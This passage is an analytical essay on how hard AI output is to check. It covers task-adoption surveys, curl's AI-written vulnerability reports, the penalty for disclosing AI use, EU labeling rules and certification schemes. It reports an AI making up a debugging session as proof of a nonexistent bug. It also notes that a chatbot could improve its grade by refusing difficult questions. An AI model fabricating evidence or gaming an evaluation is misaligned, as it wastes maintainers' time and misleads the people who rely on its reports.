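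Software has a high *m*, but below 1. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the tests for the tax program may never try a negative price. Tests also can't show whether the program was worth writing. Security is especially hard to test, because attackers look for the inputs that nobody tried.

People also have to read code, which takes time. Frey cites an older trial in which experienced developers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools have improved so much that the figure is out of date, but the trial shows that checking can use up the time AI saves, even for code.

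### Who uses AI for what

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives the share of people who use AI for a task among those who do it:

| Task | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% |
| Analyzing data | 46% |
| Reading work documents | 39% |
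| Maintaining records | 25% |

Almost nobody used generative AI at work before late 2022, so these shares also show roughly how much its use has grown since then. Software had the highest share of the ten tasks, the opposite of what the growth claim predicts. People who design software also hand more of the work to AI. Of these people, 10% said AI does all or nearly all of the task, compared with less than 7% for every other task.

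However, ease of checking doesn't explain why record-keeping had the lowest AI use in the table, since a clerk can check a record against its invoice in seconds.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) cover far more tasks in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in his or her occupation, then asked which ones the worker does and which ones the worker regularly uses AI for. They surveyed almost 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

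AI use was highest in business, finance, management and computer occupations. These include some of the easiest work to check and some of the hardest, such as business strategy, where a bad plan can take years to fail. Use was lowest in personal services and in manual tasks or tasks that involve direct contact with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may hold back AI use where the work involves care or safety. Clerical workers use AI less than its abilities would predict, and they suggest this may be because these workers have modest technology skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy.

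No task in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%. The St. Louis Fed's column *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which summarizes the paper, adds that fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate of 50% or more. So people who do the same work differ widely in whether they use AI, and the nature of the task can't explain those differences.

Workers' skill at checking might affect whether they use AI. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to do a job by hand and the other to give it to AI. Experience probably matters too. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and they suggest that workers learn on tasks with clear benefits and then try it elsewhere. A programmer might learn to trust AI on code she can test, then use it to write a market forecast that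 she has no way to check. That would fit Catalini and colleagues' prediction that people adopt AI first for work that is easy to check.

Workers also accept most of what AI gives them. In Epoch AI's survey, they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing doesn't measure quality, and there is some evidence that confidence doesn't either. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI tended to be more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their work significantly more complete or valid.

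### What people ask Claude to do

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, looked for the task traits that go with heavy AI use. They used data in which Anthropic had matched four million conversations with its chatbot Claude to job tasks, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each task from 1 to 10 on 35 traits.

Of the 35 traits, the need to generate ideas had the strongest link to heavy use, with a correlation of 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in how the tasks rank by use. None of the traits measures how hard the work is to check. The closest one is probably how predictable a task's outcome is, and people used Claude slightly less for predictable tasks. This slightly supports the growth claim, but predictability is a poor stand-in for checkability, since a picture, for example, is hard to predict but takes only seconds to check.

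The study is also a snapshot, so it can't show growth. Chat logs probably exaggerate how much AI use is programming. Whoever sorts the conversations usually doesn't know the user's job, so too many end up under generic headings, including software design. Bick and colleagues compared chat logs with their own survey and found that the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of AI use in the logs but only 22% in the survey.

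Gan's paper is about jobs and does not test the growth claim. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions from the US government's occupational database by how much they involve producing something rather than judging it. The scores correlated well (0.81) with the average of four human readers' scores. Gan then compared the same occupations across industries to see whether production-heavy ones shrank more where firms already used AI.

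The evidence for this is weak. From 2022 to 2025, an occupation with one standard deviation more production work grew 0.5% a year more slowly in sectors with one standard deviation more AI use. But the estimate for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, was about the same size, though not statistically significant. The pattern also reversed, though not significantly, once Gan accounted for firms' use of cloud services and specialized software. These estimates don't show whether people adopt AI faster for some types of task than for others.

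### The study that is missing

Nobody seems to have measured how much effort it takes to check AI's work on each task and compared that with how fast AI use grew, though a few projects come close.

The consultancy Seampoint scored verification cost for nearly 19,000 tasks. According to its paper *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*, checking is trivially easy for 90% of the tasks it considers ready for AI. But that figure partly reflects how Seampoint chose those tasks, since a bad score on verification cost alone was enough to rule a task out. Seampoint also doesn't compare the scores with what workers actually do.

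The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which AI users saved about 11 hours a week and spent more than six hours checking AI output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The survey measures how long checking takes, but one average for all office work can't show whether AI spreads faster where checking takes longer.

Simply comparing easily checked tasks with hard ones would not settle the matter, because the tasks differ in other ways:

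- **Model skill.** AI is better at some tasks than others. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), growth in AI's ability to do an occupation's tasks explains half of the variation in adoption across occupations, with no information about checking.
- **Digital inputs.** A programmer's work is already in files that an AI can read. A nurse's mostly isn't.
- **Wages.** If AI saves half an hour on a task, that is worth $30 to an employer who pays $60 an hour and $10 to one who pays $20. If training a worker to use AI costs $1,000, the first employer recovers it after 34 tasks and the second after 100.

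Model skill is the hardest of these to separate, because it partly depends on how easily work can be checked. An AI company can train a model on programming problems by running the code it writes and rewarding code that passes the tests, which is much harder to do with business strategy. A study that compared only tasks AI does equally well would therefore exclude one of the main ways easy checking could speed up adoption.

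These differences can reverse a result. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared how often businesses used Claude for a task with what the task cost to run. Each 1% of extra cost went with 3% more use, but with 0.29% less use once the researchers accounted for the characteristics of the tasks. The relationship between the effort of checking and AI use could reverse in the same way.

A good study would first measure verification cost directly. Researchers could plant errors in AI output for a few hundred tasks, time how long people take to find them, and multiply by their wages. They could then match these costs to a survey like Bick and colleagues', which asks about the same tasks several times a year. Records of what people build into their work would be a useful second measure. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) takes these from "skill files", instructions for AI agents that people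 share on GitHub, although programmers use that site more than most other workers do.

The study would also need a change that made checking easier without making AI better, such as the free tool that finds the court case behind any citation. If the growth claim is right, lawyers' use of AI for briefs should have grown more slowly after the tool appeared, relative to their use of it for contracts, which cite few cases. If Frey is right, it should have grown faster.

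Finally, researchers would have to ask who checks the work. The growth claim is about buyers, but workers answer these surveys about their own tasks. A programmer can test the code that AI wrote for a restaurant's website, but the restaurant's owner may not know how.

### Bug reports that someone else has to check

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that there are perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Anyone can report a vulnerability, meaning a bug that an attacker could exploit.

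Submitting a security report to curl is free, and the project's maintainers do the checking. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how a team of seven assesses each report. An assessment takes from a few hours to several days and usually involves more than one member. At the time, the team was getting three or four reports a week, and only a small fraction turned out to be vulnerabilities.

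Until the end of January 2026, curl paid a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a made-up report has a one in 500 chance of fooling the team. Sending the report is worth $2 on average to someone who can generate it for a few cents. If two maintainers each spend two hours dismissing it and their time is worth $50 an hour, it costs the team $200.

Curl's bug bounty received many AI-written vulnerability reports in 2025. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one in which the faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the AI had made up the debugging session offered as proof. Curl ended the bounty, and TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that payment gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

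The made-up reports then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising.

| | Reports received | What the maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | A small fraction were vulnerabilities |
| April and May 2026 | More than one a day | 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | Made-up reports "practically gone" |

The figures for 2026 come from *The pressure*, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, his post *ignore the slop* and his weekly email of October 24. He writes that by October, all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent.

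Ending the bounty may have helped, since nobody could earn money from a fake report any more, but better models are probably the bigger cause. In an informal poll, developers on 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain.

### Accurate reports still take time

Stenberg's team has more work now than when many of the reports were fake. At four hours per report, 3.5 reports a week take 14 hours. Ten a day would take 280 hours a week, a full working week for each of the team's seven people. According to his slides, better reports also take longer to assess.

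In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner for open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts. The first column below combines Stenberg's April figure for vulnerabilities with his figure for ordinary bugs earlier in the year.

| | Typical reports in 2026 | Anthropic's 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15–16% | 11% |
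| Ordinary bug | about 43% | 80% |
| Everything else | about 41% | 9% |

Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported, five were real and another 36 were problems of some other kind. One report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

A machine can help check whether a bug is real, because AI reports now often come with a small program that triggers it. Deciding whether the bug is dangerous takes someone who knows how people use curl. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains about reports that rely on odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. There are almost infinitely many such combinations, so AIs won't run out of them soon. The curl team has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowers the scanner's score a little.

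Checking a finding can cost far more than producing it. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security, which sells security products, on a scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings rated most serious would still cost more than 100 times as much as the scan.

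Better models have therefore solved curl's problem with report quality but not with workload. The reports are still worth having because they have led the team to fix dozens of real flaws. Anthropic also found a rare high-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 14, 2026. AI use in curl reporting grew because sending a report takes little effort and someone else has to check it. That use kept growing after the reports became good.

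### Sharing the work of checking

Some senders check their findings before submitting them. The security company Aisle ran its AI tools on curl for about a year, and Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. He praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. He doesn't say how many of Aisle's findings his team rejected, so Aisle's accuracy can't be compared with the scanner's.

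Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post reports of minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, and it gives attackers a little more time to exploit the flaws. The project also limits each person to two open code contributions at a time. Many of these contributions now come from AI, and Stenberg suspects that some senders don't understand the code they submit.

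Academic conferences have gone further and made submitters do some of the checking. Gan reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. From 2025 the conference required every paper to have an author registered as a reviewer, and it kept the number of reviews at about four per paper. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their own judgments has slipped since 2019. A conference can require authors to review because researchers need to publish, whereas curl has much less power over a stranger using an AI scanner.

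The team now uses AI to help review code, but people still approve every change. In his weekly email of December 5, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's scanner had sent another 25 findings that week. The maintainers put them off until after the next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

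## Labels and certificates for AI quality

A restaurant owner who can't test the code behind her website could rely on a label from someone she trusts who has checked it. Labels carry two kinds of information. An origin label, such as "AI-generated" or "human authored", shows who or what made something. A quality label shows how good it is, like the hygiene grade on a restaurant's door.

Buyers can easily mistake a label of origin for a certificate of quality. Origin is some evidence of quality where AI work is worse on average, as it seems to be among self-published ebooks. But a health tip that a doctor has corrected and one that nobody has read can both carry the label "AI-generated".

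### Why silence doesn't expose bad sellers

In theory, sellers of high-quality goods should label them even if no law requires it. Suppose five sellers have items worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20, and each can prove what his item is worth. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, $60, so the seller of the $100 item proves its worth. The remaining four items are worth $50 on average, so the seller of the $80 item does the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the seller of the $20 item is silent, and buyers can infer that his item is worth $20.

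*When Life Gives You AI* points out that the argument assumes proof is possible and free, and real markets often unravel only partway. If proof costs $15, the top three sellers still pay for it. The $40 seller would keep only $25 after paying for proof, so he prefers to stay silent with the $20 seller and collect the average of $30. If nobody can prove anything, all five sellers can claim their products are worth $100, and buyers should ignore the claims. Sellers can also be selective, as when an AI company runs ten tests on its system and publishes the best three results.

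When nutrition labels on food were voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to use them and makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. Mandatory labels changed what people bought and left them better off.

### Choosing among ten AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* also reports an experiment that Erlei and five colleagues ran with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin spot looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned about 10 cents for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

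The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw an accuracy score for each system or no information. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented systems that do well on a test and badly elsewhere. A seventh group faced nine bad systems and also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty.

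Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% of the answers right without help. The design implies these chances of a right answer from an AI system:

| Bad systems out of ten | System picked at random | System picked from those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six bad systems, the score makes the difference between an AI that is worse than the average person and one that is better.

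Showing the scores didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid bad systems. When three systems were bad, people who saw scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than people who didn't. With six, the gain was about 0.8, enough to offset the doubling in bad systems. With nine, it was only 0.3 and not statistically significant.

People adjusted too little to the quality of the market. Across the groups with and without scores, they handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The average person should have handed over every decision when three were bad and none when nine were.

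With full disclosure, the seventh group got about three more answers right in every ten than people who faced the same pool without information. They could have delegated every decision to a system they knew to be good, but they delegated only about 58% and lost around 20% of their potential earnings. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but they didn't test these. The group had only 30 people.

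### What makes a certificate useful

The accuracy score was incomplete but useful. Every good system passed, so people could rule out most of the bad ones by their low scores, without understanding anything else about them.

A high score is weaker evidence of quality when most products are bad. With nine bad systems, three of the four high scorers were bad. Picking a high scorer would have beaten the average person's own judgment only if the test had passed fewer than one in ten bad systems, instead of one in three. Certificates therefore have to be strictest in markets with the most bad products.

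The researchers recommend giving buyers simple information when they choose, in a standard format that sellers can't manipulate. In their own experiment, they always reported scores honestly and kept prices and sellers fixed. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels would keep good sellers in a market, or how hard bad sellers would work to pass the test.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

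Another problem with origin labels is that people think less of those who use them honestly. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use reduces trust because people see work done with AI as less legitimate. Rewording the disclosure didn't prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making it mandatory. They report that the loss was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate. It was larger when a third party exposed the AI use.

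Suppose a translator has a client worth $1,000 to her. Admitting that she uses AI gives her a 10% chance of losing him, which costs her $100 on average. If she stays silent and he finds out, the chance is 40%, or $400 on average. Staying silent therefore loses her less on average unless the chance that he finds out is above 25%.

The penalty for disclosing AI use therefore undermines unraveling. A translator who checks every sentence of an AI draft loses as much by admitting she used AI as one who checks nothing, and a translator who lies about it is penalized only if someone catches her. Schilke and Reimann write in an essay for the University of Arizona that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common, but that nobody knows yet.

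The penalty for disclosing AI use should matter less where buyers can judge the work themselves, and labeled AI pictures sold almost as often as human ones. Platforms can also detect AI output themselves, as Deezer does with music, instead of relying on sellers' honesty. Amazon requires authors to declare AI use but hides the declarations from shoppers, so honest authors avoid the penalty but readers can't use the information.

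### Europe's labeling law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires generative AI providers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement.

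People and businesses that use AI professionally have a separate duty to add visible labels to deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass as genuine. They must also label published AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health.

The text needs no label if someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, so a spelling check doesn't count. This exemption makes the label much more useful, because it should appear only on AI text that nobody qualified has checked. It also gives publishers who want to avoid the trust penalty a reason to hire an editor. But readers can't see whether a review took place.

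Most of the technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that signatories have to mark most content in two ways. The first is metadata, information stored in the file with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The second is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself, which should survive a screenshot that loses the metadata.

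The code is weakest on plain text, the cheapest content to produce in bulk. Text on a web page can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. It requires no mark on passages under 200 tokens, which would exempt the average Trustpilot review, at about 45 tokens. Text detectors are also less reliable, so companies may restrict them to verified experts such as researchers and journalists. A shopper who suspects that an AI wrote a page of health tips may therefore have no official way to check.

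AI companies pay for the marking and test it themselves. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories promise to test their marks and detectors before putting a system on the market. National authorities can investigate, and signing the code doesn't protect a company from them, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

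A detected mark is good evidence that AI made the content, but a missing mark is much weaker evidence that a person did. If half of the articles on some subject are AI-written and 60% of those carry a detectable mark, an unmarked article still has a 29% chance of being AI-written. People who want to deceive readers will look for tools that leave no mark, so the chance is probably higher for deceptive articles, which matter most.

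### Marks for human authors

Writers' organizations label the human work instead. The Authors Guild, an American association, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, a book qualifies if it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Writers may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite full sentences.

Members pay nothing and other authors pay $10 a title. The Guild verifies the author's identity but doesn't test the book, because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. Instead the author signs a legal agreement, and an author who lies breaches it and infringes the Guild's trademark. The Guild also limits how many new titles an author can register each year. It lists registered books in a public database, where readers can report misuse.

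Checking the database catches a scammer who prints the logo without registering his book. It does much less against an author who registers an AI-written novel under her own name. Suppose the mark would bring her 50 extra sales at $2 each, for a gain of $90 after the fee. A chance of about 1% of having to pay the Guild $10,000 would be enough to deter her. But the Guild would have to prove that AI wrote the novel, and it has said that no test can reliably do so.

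False accusations are a risk too. The publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspicions of AI use, which its author, Mia Ballard, denies (Waring 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) reports that many authors fear being wrongly accused based on imperfect detectors.

Books by People, a British company, examines the evidence more closely. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that when the company started in 2025, it certified whole publishing houses after reviewing sample books and editorial practices, and rejected automated detectors as too easy to fool. According to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), an article from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), publishers now apply for certification book by book. The company examines the author's statement and the history of the drafts, using both analysis software and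 human reviewers. Britain's Intellectual Property Office registered the company's mark after approving the mark and its rules, but its officials do not read the books.

Drafts are a signal in Spence's sense because an honest novelist produces them anyway, while a cheat has to fake them. But an AI can write three rough versions of a chapter about as easily as a finished one, so the signal may not last. Drafts should still help an honest author answer an accusation.

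Applying to Books by People is free, and approved publishers pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish (Books by People, *Become a Certified Publisher*). The company therefore earns nothing from publishers it rejects. Its main reason to be strict is that its stamp could become worthless if one certified novel were exposed as AI-written. The annual spot checks it has planned would help prevent this.

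If every human author used such a mark, readers could assume that unmarked books were AI-written. By March 2026 about 5,000 titles carried the Guild's mark, according to Literary Hub (2026). Amazon alone receives more than a million new ebooks a year with no detected AI text, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. That may change slowly as the idea spreads. Britain's Society of Authors introduced a logo in 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. The Canadian organizer writes in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that critics focus mostly on absolute proof.

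Proof of authorship would still leave readers to find out whether the book is any good.

### Certificates for AI systems

A buyer of AI advice would get more from a certificate for the system that gives the advice. The AI Act has a procedure for this, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The company assesses most of these systems itself. For others, including many medical devices, a licensed private assessor called a notified body must approve the product after examining the company's technical documents and quality controls. The assessor's identification number appears beside the CE mark on the product, so a customer or regulator can trace a false claim.

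The company chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor has some reason to be lenient. The risk of losing its license discourages this, but only if someone notices its mistakes.

### What restaurant grades get right

Restaurant diners face a similar problem. They can't see the kitchen, and if they fall ill two days later, they may not know which meal caused it. Many cities therefore send inspectors, who arrive unannounced and give each kitchen a grade that the restaurant must post. *When Life Gives You AI* cites research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones.

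| Scheme | Who pays | What someone tests | How a fake gets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Local government, often through license fees | The kitchen | The inspector's own records |
| AI Act marks | The AI company | The company's marks and detectors | Detection tools, regulators |
| Human Authored | The author or the Guild | The author's identity | Public database, readers' reports |
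| Books by People | The publisher, once approved | Drafts and editorial practices | Public directory, spot checks |
| Notified bodies | The AI company | Technical documents and quality controls | Number beside the CE mark |

Restaurant grades have three advantages over most of the AI schemes. The inspector tests something diners care about, the restaurant can't shop around for a lenient inspector, and a bad restaurant has to post its grade too, so bad grades become public without unraveling.

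An inspector could grade a health chatbot in much the same way, by asking it 500 questions and having doctors check the answers. If checking each answer cost $45, as checking a page of health tips does in the seller's example, the test would cost $22,500, or about 2 cents for each of a million users. If the chatbot gave bad answers 5% of the time, the test would measure that rate to within about two percentage points. The inspector would have to repeat the test whenever the system changed, using new questions each time because a company could train its system on the old ones. Even monthly tests would cost only 27 cents per user per year.

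AI answers are harder to grade than restaurant kitchens, though. Most of the evidence that grades work comes from goods that are fairly simple to regulate, and the results in health care were mixed. Public report cards changed how hospitals and doctors behaved, but partly by encouraging them to avoid the patients most likely to do badly. A chatbot could similarly improve its grade by refusing difficult questions, so an inspector would have to count refusals as well as errors.
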